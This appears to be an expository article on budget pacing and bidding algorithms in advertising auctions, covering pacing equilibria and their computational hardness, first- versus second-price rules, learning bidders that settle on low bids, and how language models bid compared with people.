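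Adaptive pacing can't replace the margin. It lowers μ after a string of losses, but only to zero, where the bid equals the estimate. A bidder whose estimate is too low for the market can therefore keep losing without spending any of its budget.

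## When every bidder adjusts to a budget

Adaptive pacing treats rivals' bids as given, but on an advertising platform most rivals have budgets too, and software scales their bids in the same way. If Ben's multiplier falls, Ada may win more auctions, overspend and have to lower her own multiplier. Or, if Ben's bids were setting the prices she paid, she may win the same auctions for less and be able to raise her multiplier. Conitzer and colleagues observe that because the effect can go either way, it is not obvious that there is a set of multipliers that suits every bidder at once.

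### Four conditions and two piano shops

They call such a set a pacing equilibrium. It gives each bidder a multiplier, α, between 0 and 1, and divides up the items so that four conditions hold:

1. Only the highest scaled bid, αv, wins an item. Bidders who tie can split it.
2. Every item with a positive bid sells completely.
3. Nobody spends more than their budget.
4. Anybody with money left over has a multiplier of 1.

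Bidders who tie for the highest bid pay their own bid, because it equals the highest competing one. The fourth condition rules out shading that the budget does not require. Together, the conditions make each multiplier a best response to the others' bids, since a bidder's best strategy is to shade its bids just enough to stay within budget.

Ada and Ben now advertise their piano shops online, and two large blocks of page views are for sale. Block X is worth 4 to Ada and 2 to Ben. Block Y is worth 2 to Ada and 4 to Ben. Ada has a budget of 2 and Ben has 1. This market has exactly two pacing equilibria.

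| | Ada's α = 1, Ben's α = 0.5 | Ada's α = 0.5, Ben's α = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Bids for X (Ada, Ben) | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |
| Bids for Y (Ada, Ben) | 2, 2 | 1, 4 |
| Ada gets | X for 1, half of Y for 1 | X for 2 |
| Ben gets | half of Y for 1 | Y for 1 |
| Ada's gain | 3 | 2 |
| Ben's gain | 1 | 3 |
| Total value | 7 | 8 |

Both shops spend their whole budgets in both equilibria, so the seller collects 3 in each. Ada prefers the first equilibrium and Ben prefers the second, because each gains when the other shades. If both start with full bids, they end up in the first, because Ada can afford to keep bidding her full value, but Ben would owe 2 for Y and has to cut his bids in half.

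A block can stand for thousands of similar page views, so sharing Y equally can mean that each advertiser wins the same number of them. Conitzer and colleagues ran adaptive pacing in simulated markets, starting from equilibrium multipliers. The bids of tied advertisers kept crossing, and each advertiser's share of a block ended up within 7 percentage points of its equilibrium share.

Two equilibria of the same market can differ much more than these do. Conitzer and colleagues constructed a market with four items that brings in revenue of 102 in one equilibrium and 3 in another. They also generated small markets at random. Among those they could solve, the best and worst equilibria brought in the same revenue at least 97% of the time, though the largest gap was 44%. In 43 markets based on real auction data, they found only one difference in revenue, of 0.03%, but they had to condense each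 of these markets to ten bidders and at most 15 blocks to make the calculations possible.

Pacing also brings back the tactic of draining a rival's budget. Suppose one bidder values each of two items at 100 but has a budget of 0.99. A rival with unlimited money values the first item at 0.98 and the second at 101. If both report their values truthfully, the first bidder gets the first item for 0.98, and the rival pays 100 for the second and gains 1. If the rival instead reports a value of 1 for the first item, the first bidder can no longer afford to win that item outright. The first bidder's multiplier falls to 0.01, so it bids 1 for the second item, and the rival wins that item for 1 and gains about 100. Revenue drops from 100.98 to 2. In simulations, Conitzer and colleagues found that bidders had less reason to misreport their values or budgets as the number of bidders grew.

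### An equilibrium exists, but bidders may not reach it

Conitzer and colleagues proved that every market of this kind has a pacing equilibrium. A tiny change in a multiplier can give a whole item to a different bidder, and standard existence theorems do not allow such jumps. The researchers therefore studied a smoothed market in which bidders just below the highest bid also get a share. This market has equilibria, which approach a set of multipliers that meets the four conditions as the smoothing shrinks to zero.

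This proof gives no practical way to find the equilibrium. Letting each bidder in turn switch to its best multiplier may never reach one, because the multipliers can cycle. In an example with three bidders and six auctions, the second bidder would spend 1,928 at full bids but has a budget of 1,300, so it cuts its multiplier to 0.2. An item that the first bidder had been losing now costs it about 60 instead of 301. The first bidder spends its entire budget of 60 on that item and cuts its own multiplier to 0.49.

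This halves the price the second bidder pays for its most valuable item. The second bidder can then afford to bid its full values again and wins back the contested item. The first bidder now has money to spare, so it also returns to full bids, and both are back where they started. The market has an equilibrium, but this procedure never reaches it.

### Why finding one is hard

Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if some method solves it in polynomial time, meaning that the time needed grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution, but nobody has found polynomial-time methods for all of them. The best-known example is finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game. A problem is PPAD-hard if a polynomial-time method for it would give one for every problem in the class. In their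 work on the complexity of pacing, Chen and colleagues proved that finding a pacing equilibrium is PPAD-hard and that the problem is in PPAD.

The second-price rule causes the difficulty, because one bidder's multiplier can set another's costs without the two really competing. Chen and Li (2025) illustrate this in *Constant Inapproximability of Pacing Equilibria in Second-Price Auctions* by building a logic gate out of advertisers. Suppose a block is worth 1 to Ben and 1,000 to Ada. Ada always wins it, at a price equal to Ben's multiplier. She has a budget of 100.70 and also values a second block at 200, for which a rich rival always bids 100. If she wins the second block outright, she pays 100 and has 0.70 left for the first.

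When Ben's multiplier is 0.5, Ada pays 100.50 in total and has money left over, so her multiplier must be 1. When Ben's multiplier is 1, she would owe 101, which is more than she has, so her multiplier falls to 0.5, where she ties with the rich rival and can buy slightly less than the whole second block. Ada's multiplier is therefore high when Ben's is low and low when his is high, like the output of a NOT gate in a computer circuit. Chen and Li used several kinds of gate to turn a circuit problem known to be PPAD-hard into a market, so any method for finding the market's equilibrium would also solve the circuit problem.

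Accepting an approximate answer does not make the problem much easier. Chen and Li relaxed the fourth condition so that a bidder may shade after spending most of its budget. They proved that the problem stays PPAD-hard even if bidders may leave any fixed share below a third unspent and nobody bids on more than four items. For example, it is hard to find multipliers at which everyone who shades spends at least 70% of their budget. The earlier result of Chen and colleagues covered only approximations that become more exact as the market grows.

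These are worst-case results. They imply that no simple adjustment rule, including adaptive pacing, can bring bidders quickly to an equilibrium in every second-price market, unless all PPAD problems can be solved efficiently. In 2007, Christian Borgs and colleagues had conjectured that a rule of this sort would converge efficiently, and their experiments supported the conjecture.

Some smaller markets are tractable. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Pacing Equilibria in Second-Price Auctions with Few Goods*, give a polynomial-time method for markets with a fixed number of items, however many bidders there are. An item can again be a block of similar page views. Their method searches over the highest bid on each item, because these bids determine every multiplier. In the piano-shop example, suppose the highest bids are 4 for X and 2 for Y. Ben's multiplier must then be 0.5. A higher multiplier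 would put his bid for Y above 2, and with a lower one he would win nothing, keep his budget and have no reason to shade. Huang and colleagues credit Yan, Wang and Liu with a method for markets where the number of bidders is fixed instead.

### Why first-price markets are easier

If winners pay their own scaled bids and the same four conditions apply, the equilibrium multipliers are unique. Conitzer, Kroer and colleagues (2019) prove this in *Pacing Equilibrium in First-Price Auction Markets* by taking any two sets of multipliers that keep everyone within budget and giving each bidder the higher of their two. The new set is also affordable. Ada's multiplier comes from one of the original sets, and her rivals now bid at least as much as they did in that set. She therefore wins no more than she did there, at the same price, because she pays her own bid. So one affordable set is at least as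 high as all the others for every bidder, and this set is the equilibrium.

The argument fails under the second-price rule. The higher of each bidder's two multipliers is 1, but if both bid their full values, Ben owes 2 for Y with a budget of only 1, because raising Ada's multiplier raises the price he pays. Under the first-price rule, the only equilibrium has multipliers of 0.5 for Ada and 0.25 for Ben. Ada gets X for 2 and Ben gets Y for 1.

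The first-price equilibrium is also easy to compute, because it solves a convex optimisation problem. In such a problem, a method that keeps improving its answer cannot get stuck short of the best one. Revenue is also more predictable. An extra unit of budget never lowers revenue and raises it by at most one unit, whereas in the second-price market above, a rival's slightly higher claim for one item cut revenue by 98%.

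First-price bidders still have their usual reason to shade their bids, even when their budgets are ample. In *Nash Equilibria in Auctions with Pacing Strategies*, Filos-Ratsikas, Kokkalis and Latifian (2026) study bidders without budget limits who each choose one multiplier for many first-price auctions to maximize their gain. In this setting, an equilibrium may not exist, even with two bidders and two items.

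Suppose X and Y are each worth 10 to Ada, while Ben wants only Y, which is worth 6 to him. Ada can win X with any bid, but she has to use the same multiplier for both items. While the bids for Y are low, she and Ben keep outbidding each other. Once she has to bid more than 5 to win Y, she also pays more than 5 for X and gains less than 10 in total. She does better by dropping her multiplier to zero, since she then gets X for nothing and gains 10. Ben can then win Y with a tiny bid, so he lowers his, and Ada starts bidding for Y again.

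Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues proved that deciding whether such a market has an equilibrium is NP-complete, so no known fast method works for every market. When an equilibrium exists, its total value is at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible. In some markets, even the best equilibrium reaches only this share.

### Large markets and close rivals

Hardness proofs rely on a few carefully arranged bidders and items. *Repeated Auctions with Budgets in Ad Exchanges* (Balseiro, Besbes and Weintraub, 2015) instead models a market so large that each advertiser can treat rivals' bids as draws from a fixed distribution. Each advertiser picks the best multiplier against that distribution, and in equilibrium the resulting bids follow the same distribution. According to Conitzer and colleagues, this approach guarantees that an equilibrium exists and gives exact formulas in some cases, but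 it assumes no ties and independent bidder values for the same page view.

For example, suppose each auction brings together four advertisers from a large pool. Their values are uniform between 0 and 10, and each has a budget of 0.90 per auction it enters. If everyone uses the multiplier α, the advertiser with the highest value wins and pays α times the second-highest value. The second-highest value averages 6, and each advertiser wins a quarter of its auctions, so it spends 1.5α per auction on average. This equals 0.90 when α is 0.6. The same advertisers win as with truthful bids, but the average price falls from 6 to 3.60.

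Balseiro and Gur had proved that bidders reach such an equilibrium if they all adjust their multipliers by adaptive pacing, but only under a strong assumption about how spending responds to multipliers. Afiouni and Kroer looked for a condition with a clear economic meaning, in markets with very many varied auctions.

When a rival raises its multiplier slightly, Ada pays more for items on which that rival is the runner-up (the price effect). She also loses items she had been narrowly winning against that rival, and no longer pays for them (the displacement effect). When Ada raises her own multiplier, the prices of the items she already wins stay the same, and her spending rises only because she now wins items she had been narrowly losing.

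Suppose Ada spends 100 a day and one rival sets all her prices. If the rival raises its multiplier by 1%, higher prices add 1 to her spending. Suppose she also loses auctions she had narrowly won, which had cost her 0.80, so her spending rises by only 0.20. Raising her own multiplier by 1% would add 0.80, because for small changes the auctions she would gain cost the same as those she lost. To get back to her budget, she needs to cut her multiplier by only about a quarter of 1%. If the rival is in a similar position, it responds with a change a quarter as large as hers, and the adjustments soon die out. But if Ada's narrow wins had cost only 0.30, the rival's change would add 0.70 to her spending, and she would have to cut her multiplier by about 2.3%. Each adjustment could then set off a larger one.

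Afiouni and Kroer's condition, own-spend dominance, is that a bidder's spending responds more to its own multiplier than to all its rivals' multipliers together. Equivalently, the part of the price effect that displacement does not offset is less than half of the bidder's spending. If the condition holds for every bidder wherever they exactly use up their budgets, the equilibrium is unique, and bidders who repeatedly switch to their best multiplier converge to it. If it holds at every multiplier that might be relevant, adaptive pacing with shrinking steps also converges. Under the first-price rule the condition always holds, because a rival's higher bid can only reduce what a bidder spends.

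A bidder who wins everything by a wide margin does not meet the condition. Its rivals' bids set its costs, but a small change in its own multiplier does not affect what it wins or pays, which is why Ada's block worked as part of a logic gate. Even a market with thousands of advertisers can include such a bidder if one of them faces only weak competition for its audience.

Afiouni and Kroer estimate how much competition is enough in a model where each advertiser's value varies at random from one page view to the next. With a moderate amount of variation, a bidder meets the condition if it wins less than 86.6% of every type of page view it pays for. One rival for each type is enough if the rival's average bid, even at the lowest multiplier it might use, is at least half the bidder's average value. If rivals' bids might fall to a tenth of that value, Afiouni and Kroer's formula gives 16 as the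 number needed.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and Afiouni and Kroer do not settle how often bidders converge without it. They suggest that a platform could check its own market, because both effects depend only on the two highest bids in each auction and the gap between them.

### Guarantees that do not need an equilibrium

Gaitonde and colleagues instead asked how well the market does if multipliers never settle. They measured this by liquid welfare, the sum of each bidder's budget or value received, whichever is smaller. An all-knowing seller could charge at most this much for a given allocation. In both equilibria of the piano-shop example, Ada's and Ben's budgets are smaller than the value they receive, so liquid welfare is 2 + 1 = 3.

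The four conditions imply that liquid welfare at a pacing equilibrium is at least half of the best possible. A bidder who has spent its whole budget contributes as much to liquid welfare as it can. Every other bidder bids its full value, so if it lost an item that it gets in the best allocation, someone else paid at least that value for it. The best possible liquid welfare is therefore at most the actual liquid welfare plus the seller's revenue. Revenue cannot exceed liquid welfare, because no bidder pays more than its budget or more than its items are worth to it.

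This argument applies only at an equilibrium. Gaitonde and colleagues proved that if every bidder uses adaptive pacing, average liquid welfare over the whole series of auctions is at least half of the highest that any allocation of the items could achieve, whether or not the multipliers converge. The result holds however bidders' values in an auction are related, and it also covers first-price auctions and search engines' auctions for several positions. In simulations with data from Bing, another popular learning method gave individual bidders lower regret than adaptive pacing but led to lower liquid welfare.

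No guarantee better than half the best possible liquid welfare is possible, even at an equilibrium. Suppose X and Y are each worth 100 to Ada, who has a budget of 1, and Y is worth 1 to Ben, who has plenty of money. At an equilibrium, Ada gets X for nothing and Y for 1, so liquid welfare is 1. If Ben had Y instead, it would be 2. But total value is 200 when Ada gets both items and 101 when Ben gets Y, so the equilibrium is better by that measure. Liquid welfare counts each bidder's value only up to what they can pay, which makes it a reasonable measure for a platform's revenue and a more debatable one for what advertisers gain.

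### Bidders with a target return

Many advertisers now ask their software to win as much value as possible while earning at least a set return on spending. With a target return of 1, the total value of the items won must be at least the total price paid. This goal changes the best bid even in a second-price auction. Suppose X is worth 10 to such a bidder and costs 4, and Y is worth 5 and costs 9. Together they are worth 15 and cost 13, so the bidder can buy both and still meet its target. To win Y, it has to bid more than 9, which is 1.8 times Y's value.

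If Y costs 9 because a rival values it at 9, the item has gone to the wrong bidder, and total value is 15 instead of 19. In their review, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues report that Aggarwal and colleagues found that second-price auctions lose half the best possible value in the worst case. First-price auctions have the same worst case for these bidders, so charging the second-highest bid gives no better guarantee. The worst case is slightly worse in first-price markets that mix these bidders with ordinary ones who care about the price. Sellers can improve on the second-price guarantee by using information about values to raise some bids or set reserve prices.

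Finding an equilibrium is also hard when bidders have return targets. Chen and Li note that Li and Tang extended the pacing equilibrium to these bidders and proved that in second-price auctions one always exists but is PPAD-hard to find.

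## Trial-and-error learners and low bids

Adaptive pacing starts from a formula for the best bid and learns one number, the shadow price. Other bidding programs have no formula, so they try different bids, record what each one earned, and use the profitable ones more often. When several of these programs compete in repeated auctions, they sometimes end up bidding far below the item's value, although nobody told them to cooperate. Many economists call this algorithmic collusion. Bid suppression is a more neutral name for bids and revenue below the competitive level because it doesn't imply a cause.

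### A table of bids

Suppose Ada's and Ben's shops compete all day for advertising slots worth 1 to either shop, and both leave the bidding to a method called Q-learning. Each program keeps a table with an estimate for every bid it can make, covering what the bid earns now and what the program can earn afterwards. In most auctions the program makes the bid with the highest estimate. Now and then it explores, which means that it picks a bid at random. After each auction it updates the estimate for the bid it has just made:

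new estimate = 0.95 × old estimate + 0.05 × (gain + δ × highest estimate in the table).

Here δ is how much a gain of 1 in the next auction is worth today. If δ is 0.99 and both programs always bid 0.30, each wins half the time and gains 0.35 per auction on average. The estimate for 0.30 then settles around 0.35/(1 − 0.99), or 35. A single win moves it to 35.02 and a single loss to 34.98. The estimates for other bids don't change, even if they are out of date.

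Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, simulated two such programs with 19 possible bids, from 0.05 to 0.95. They ran 1,000 simulations of a million auctions each under each rule. The programs' initial estimates of what each bid would earn were set higher than any bid could earn, so that they would try every bid early on. The chance of exploring began at 2.5% and fell towards zero. Each program received only its own results.

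In a single auction, both bidders should bid 0.95 under either rule. The programs did so under the second-price rule, and the seller's revenue was 0.95 per auction. Under the first-price rule, average revenue was 0.24.

### Why the first-price bids stayed low

Suppose both programs are bidding 0.30 under the first-price rule. Ada's program tries 0.35, wins and gains 0.65, compared with its usual average gain of 0.35. After a few such trials it switches to 0.35. Ben's program then loses every time at 0.30, so its estimate for that bid falls until another bid looks better. Eventually both programs bid 0.35 and share the wins again, but their average gain is only 0.325. Ada's program still has a high estimate for 0.30 from when both bid that amount, so it goes back to it. With some luck, Ben's program lowers its bid at about the same time.

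The second-price rule breaks this cycle. Ada's program would pay Ben's bid of 0.30 whether it bid 0.35 or 0.90, so nothing keeps its new bid close to the old one. Under the first-price rule, a bid of 0.35 earns more than a bid of 0.90, and the two programs' bids tend to return to near the level they left.

Banchio and Skrzypacz tested this explanation against three others. They first charged the winner a mixture of the winning and losing bids. The share of low outcomes rose only gradually with the weight on the winning bid, whereas if the lack of a dominant strategy were the cause, low bids should have appeared as soon as that bid counted at all. They then limited both first-price and second-price programs to neighbouring bids. This made little difference, which suggests that the gap does not arise because first-price programs rarely find a profitable change by chance. Without the limit,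 every bid above a shared bid of 0.35 is profitable under the second-price rule, but only those below 0.65 are under the first-price rule. The starting point did not explain the gap either, because second-price programs that began at a shared bid of 0.40 returned to competitive bidding, given enough exploration. But when the researchers added an artificial push towards lower bids, even second-price programs settled below the competitive level.

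Bids stopped falling before they reached 0.05 because a bid that low almost never wins while the programs are still bidding at random, so their estimate of its value drops early. When Banchio and Skrzypacz added useless bids below zero, which made early wins at 0.05 more common, the programs settled at 0.05 more often.

Competition returned when the first-price seller announced the lowest bid that would have won. A program can use this to work out what every bid in its table would have earned and update all its estimates. Once both programs bid 0.35, the estimate for 0.30 falls, because 0.30 would have won nothing. Bids rose to about 0.90. Google began giving bidders this information when it moved its exchange to first-price rules.

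### What low bids mean

Banchio and Skrzypacz acknowledge that the same announcement could backfire with programs that remember rivals' bids, because such programs could use it to detect cheating. The right remedy therefore depends on what keeps bids low, and researchers disagree about that.

Calvano and colleagues found behavior close to a cartel's in a simulated pricing game. Their Q-learners could see past prices, and when one cut its price, the others punished it for a while before gradually returning to high prices. This resembles strategies in the theory of repeated auctions. Banchio and Skrzypacz's programs could not follow such a strategy because they had no record of past auctions beyond their Q-tables.

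Low bids don't require punishment, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (Banchio and Mantegazza, 2022). In the paper's simplest game, Ada and Ben each have $2 and can either keep it or put it into a pool, which grows by 80% and is split equally between them. Each ends up with $3.60 if both invest and $2 if neither does. Keeping the money leaves a player 20 cents better off than investing it, whatever the other does, yet two Q-learners invest most of the time.

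This happens because the programs update the two estimates at different speeds. While both keep their money, the estimate for keeping falls quickly, but the estimate for investing stays close to what it was when both invested, because neither program tries investing often. Both therefore switch back to investing at nearly the same time. Banchio and Mantegazza call this spontaneous coupling. The programs explore independently, but their errors move together because each one's payoff depends on what both do.

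More exploration can prevent coupling. For programs that start with identical estimates, this requires the chance of a random choice to be at least 1 − √((2 − g)/g), where g is the factor by which the pool grows. The threshold is 67% when g is 1.8 and 18% when g is 1.2. Below it, the starting estimates determine whether the programs couple. Updating all estimates at the same speed also prevents coupling, which is consistent with the result for announced winning bids.

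Low bids may also simply reflect a failure to learn. Bichler, Gupta and Oberlechner (2024), in *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions*, reproduced the low first-price bids and then changed the settings. Programs reached the one-shot prediction when their estimates started at zero and their chance of exploring stayed constant. Reducing δ from 0.99 to 0.25 also brought bids closer to it. Two programs running Exp3, a standard method that picks bids at random but favours those that have done well, reached it quickly, and a Q-learner facing Exp3 reached it more slowly. Most other pairings also reached equilibrium, and Bichler and colleagues conclude that collusion is the exception.

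*Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (Conjeaud, 2026) studies whether shop owners would choose the settings that keep bids low. Before the programs start, two owners each decide how often their Q-learner explores. In every equilibrium, both earn strictly more than they would under competition, including in second-price auctions. If Ada's program never explores and Ben's does, both end up making the competitive bid most of the time, but Ben's occasional random low bids let Ada win some auctions at a low price. Ada can therefore always earn more than the competitive payoff, and so can Ben.

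Under this guarantee, the extra gain could be tiny, so the guarantee is compatible with Banchio and Skrzypacz's competitive second-price bids. In Conjeaud's simulations of a pricing game, the owners of the pricing programs chose more exploration than was best for them jointly. A program that explores more learns sooner that undercutting is profitable, and it profits until the other program catches up. The extra exploration weakened collusion but did not end it.

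The question also matters because American and European competition law both require evidence of an agreement or concerted practice, and no authority has yet penalised programs that arrived at low bids or high prices purely by learning independently.

### Six experiments on common terms

Most of these studies use one kind of program. *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (Rawat, 2026) compares several in six experiments, each with 192 to 1,024 simulated runs of up to 100,000 auctions. Rawat tested each market feature and program setting at a low and a high level, such as two or four bidders, in combinations that separate each factor's average effect on revenue.

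Two experiments use Q-learning, one with a constant value of 1 and one with values that vary between auctions. Two use contextual bandits, which estimate the immediate gain from each bid given what the bidder knows about the item. One, LinUCB, adds a bonus to uncertain estimates. The other, Thompson sampling, draws a plausible estimate at random for each bid and picks the bid with the highest estimate. The last two experiments use pacing programs with budgets that refill every 1,000 auctions. One program adjusts a shadow price, much as adaptive pacing does, and the other tracks how far spending is ahead of or behind schedule.

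| Program | First-price revenue | Second-price revenue | First-price gap | Largest effect, as a share of average revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, constant value | 0.819 | 0.813 | +0.8% | Four bidders instead of two: +21% |
| Q-learning, varying values | 0.432 | 0.486 | −11.0% | Four bidders instead of two: +24% |
| LinUCB | 0.411 | 0.507 | −19.0% | Four bidders instead of two: +57% |
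| Thompson sampling | 0.486 | 0.532 | −8.7% | Four bidders instead of two: +21% |
| Shadow-price pacing | 4,441 | 4,073 | +9.0% | Budgets four times as large: +94% |
| Schedule pacing | 4,109 | 3,193 | +28.7% | Budgets four times as large: +72% |

Revenue in the first four rows is per auction. In the last two it is per 1,000 auctions of more valuable items.

In every experiment, either the number of bidders or the size of their budgets mattered most. The learning rate hardly mattered, but several other program settings did. In the first experiment, programs that gave weight to future rewards brought in about 11% less revenue than programs that did not. Programs that updated only the bid they had just made brought in about 9% more than programs that updated every bid. Banchio and Skrzypacz found the reverse in first-price auctions, though most of the gain here came under the second-price rule.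 With both bandit methods, more exploration lowered revenue by 7% to 8%. Rawat found that the starting estimates had a negligible effect, whereas Bichler and colleagues found that they could decide the outcome. Rawat's figure is an average over many markets, including those with four bidders or a reserve price, where low bids are less likely to become established.

Averaging also explains the tiny gap in the first row. Rawat's estimates imply that the first-price rule earned about 0.06 more per auction than the second-price rule with two bidders, and about 0.05 less with four. It earned about 0.04 less when the programs gave weight to the future and 0.05 more when they did not. The effect of weighting the future fits Banchio and Skrzypacz's result, since their programs weighted it heavily, though their gap of 0.71 is far larger.

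First-price auctions can bring in less revenue than second-price auctions mainly because bidders in the second-price auctions overbid. In the experiment with Q-learning and varying values, the one-shot equilibrium would bring in 0.44 on average under either rule. Revenue was about 2% below this with the first-price programs and about 10% above it with the second-price programs, which overbid as people do in the laboratory.

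The seller's first-price advantage in the pacing experiments also depends on how the bidding programs were designed. In half the runs with shadow-price pacing, the programs were designed only to get as much value as their budget could buy, and the two rules earned the seller practically the same. The whole advantage came from programs that also counted unspent money as valuable. These scaled their bids to fit the budget but did not shade them further for the first-price rule, although an advertiser who cares about gain should. A winner with a large budget therefore paid close to full value. Better first-price software would probably reduce the seller's advantage.

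### Budgets that look like collusion

Suppose a seller knows that a slot is worth 10 to an advertiser and keeps seeing bids of 6.32. The bids may come from a program that has learned to keep prices down, or from the advertiser with 200 to spend over 100 auctions, for whom 6.32 is the best bid. If all the advertisers are pacing their budgets, prices fall across the market even though nobody is colluding.

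Rawat warns that the two cases look alike in data on bids and revenue but call for opposite responses. A seller who suspects that first-price programs have learned to bid low might switch to the second-price rule, which earned more with bandit learners. But if the bidders were pacing, by Rawat's figures the switch would cut revenue by 8% with shadow-price pacing and 22% with schedule pacing.

A change in budget can distinguish an advertiser that bids low to pace its spending from a program that has settled on low bids despite having ample money. If its budget rose from 200 to 300, the pacing advertiser would raise its bid from 6.32 to 7.75, while the program would have no reason to change. A platform that handles advertisers' budgets can look for this difference, but an outside regulator who sees only prices cannot.

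### Misreporting to one's own program

Low bids can also arise under the second-price rule if the bidders' values differ. *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) considers users who each report an item's value to a program that bids for them in a long series of auctions. The programs use multiplicative weights, a method that gives a weight to every possible bid up to the reported value and picks bids at random in proportion to their weights. After each auction, the program raises the weight of each bid according to what that bid would have earned.

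Suppose Ada reports 1 and Ben reports 0.50. Early on, both programs bid almost anything. Whenever Ada's program bids below 0.50, it risks losing a profitable item, so the weights on those bids shrink until it always bids above 0.50. From then on, every bid Ben's program can make earns zero, so its weights stop changing. It keeps bidding at random between 0 and 0.50, slightly more often near the top because higher bids won a few early auctions.

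Ada wins every time and pays about 0.27 on average, compared with 0.50 under truthful bidding. Neither program has any regret, because no fixed bid would have done better against the other's bids. Kolumbus and Nisan prove that with two such programs the price always ends up below the lower of the two values. They also note that the programs would have ended up bidding truthfully if both had first bid purely at random for a long time.

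Suppose the slot is worth only 0.40 to Ada. If she reports this honestly, Ben's program outbids hers and she gains nothing. If she reports 1, her program wins every auction at about 0.27 and she gains about 0.13 each time, although Ben values the slot more. Since the price is a little over half of Ben's report, she gains by exaggerating as long as he reports somewhat less than 0.80, twice her value. Honest reporting is therefore not a dominant strategy when bidders report to their own learning programs, as it is when they report directly to the auctioneer in a second-price auction.

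The first-price rule reverses this. If Ada's program won with bids of 0.30, Ben's would learn that 0.35 earns a profit, so prices would rise towards 0.50. Ada's program also learns not to bid much more than that, because it pays what it bids. Kolumbus and Nisan show that for a broad class of learning programs, if the bids settle, the user with the higher value wins and pays about the other user's value. Each user then does best by telling the program their true value. With two advertising positions for sale, honest reports are no longer best. One user exaggerates, the other understates a little, and the seller collects 11% of the total value instead of the 31% it would get from honest reports.

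These results seem to contradict Banchio and Skrzypacz, who found competitive bids under the second-price rule and low bids under the first-price rule. In their auctions, both bidders had the same value and the highest possible bid was slightly below it, so a loser could always gain by bidding higher. In Kolumbus and Nisan's auctions, the losing program cannot gain from any bid. Kolumbus and Nisan's programs also learn what every bid would have earned, and Banchio and Skrzypacz found that this information restored competition under the first-price rule.

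Users can push second-price revenue even lower by paying one another. In *Games with Payments between Learning Agents* (2024), the user with the highest value gives rivals a tiny reward for bidding zero. Rivals who would have lost anyway now do best by bidding zero, and their programs learn to do so on their own. The highest-value user's program then wins and pays nothing in the auction, as it would if the users had formed a bidding ring.

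### From simulations to real markets

Simulated bidders meet the same rivals under the same conditions for a very long time. In Rawat's experiment with constant values, revenue typically took 55,000 auctions to settle. Real advertisers may face different rivals in every auction. Bichler and colleagues therefore also ran Exp3 with values that changed at random, and the programs learned the standard equilibrium bids. Kolumbus and Nisan expect second-price auctions to lose less revenue when there are many advertisers, but they say it is far from clear that the loss would be small.

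Evidence from actual auctions is hard to interpret. Some exchanges reported large revenue losses after moving to first-price rules, which is consistent with Banchio and Skrzypacz's simulations. But exchanges switched at different times, and advertising budgets rise and fall with the economy. Researchers also cannot observe what a slot was worth to each bidder, so they cannot tell whether a bid was below the equilibrium.

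Bichler and colleagues offer an explanation without collusion. Advertising agencies often compete on return on investment, the gain per unit of money spent, so they especially favor cheap wins. With two such bidders, values uniform between 0 and 1, and a reserve price of 0.05, a bidder with a value of 1 should bid 0.25 under the first-price rule, compared with 0.50 for a bidder who wants the largest gain. Under the second-price rule, both kinds of bidder should still bid their values. First-price revenue is therefore lower even in equilibrium, and the difference shrinks as more bidders join.

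The clearest field evidence concerns posted prices. Assad and colleagues found that margins at German petrol stations rose by 9% to 28% after the stations adopted pricing software. This shows that automated sellers can raise prices in a real market. However, petrol stations can see one another's prices all day, while sealed bidders often learn only whether they won.

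## Language models as bidders

A Q-learning program needs tens of thousands of auctions to settle on a bid. A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, can bid in its first auction because its developers have already trained it on large amounts of text and a user can explain the rules to it. Researchers have mostly tested language models in single auctions without budgets. Fewer studies cover repeated auctions with limited budgets, and most of those use payment rules other than the second-price rule.

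### Errors in the opposite direction from people's

In *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, Shah, Zhu and colleagues tested five models in seven kinds of auction, with three copies of the same model bidding against one another. They gave each copy a value or an estimate, explained the rules and told it to maximise its expected profit.

For each kind of auction, the researchers took the average distance between the actual bid and the bid that theory recommends, and divided it by the average recommended bid. If the recommended bids average 25 and the actual bids differ from them by 2 on average, the error is 8%. Under the second-price rule with private values, the recommended bid is the bidder's value.

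The figures for people are approximate because published experiments seldom include every bid. Shah and colleagues simulated human bids from summaries, such as the share of bids above value, and measured the simulated bids.

| Auction | People | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Llama-3-8B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-price, private values | 24.8% | 27.6% | 24.1% | 27.1% | 38.2% | 0.1% |
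| Second-price, private values | 5.6% | 8.7% | 9.7% | 3.0% | 54.9% | 0.2% |
| Second-price, related private values | 9.3% | 10.7% | 9.6% | 8.0% | 53.1% | 1.4% |
| Clock, exits visible | 3.5% | 0.8% | 5.7% | – | – | – |
| Clock, exits hidden | 5.8% | 0.5% | – | 1.3% | – | – |
| First-price, common value | 47.6% | 60.0% | 54.1% | 59.5% | 53.7% | 30.2% |
| Second-price, common value | 18.2% | 40.6% | 27.2% | 30.9% | 32.3% | 14.8% |

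A dash means the model produced too few usable bids. "Related" values have one part that all bidders share and one part specific to each bidder, but each bidder still knows their own total. The clock auctions also use related values.

When they err in second-price auctions with private values, people usually bid too high and most language models usually bid too low. About 92% of the human bids that differ from value are too high. Among bids more than 2% away from value, 81% of GPT-4o's were too low, as were 94% of Llama's and all of Gemini's. Claude 3.5 Haiku was the exception, with about two-thirds of such bids too high. A small underbid or overbid costs little because it seldom changes who wins.

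Auction formats ranked similarly by difficulty for people and for the three large models that answer without extended reasoning (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash). First-price auctions produced larger errors than second-price auctions, and clock auctions produced smaller errors than sealed-bid auctions. Among the five private-value formats, GPT-4o matched people on which format produced larger errors in eight of the ten possible pairs. Llama, a much smaller model, showed the reverse order. Shah and colleagues conclude that a panel of models could help a designer guess which of two auctions people will find harder, but not the size or direction of people's errors.

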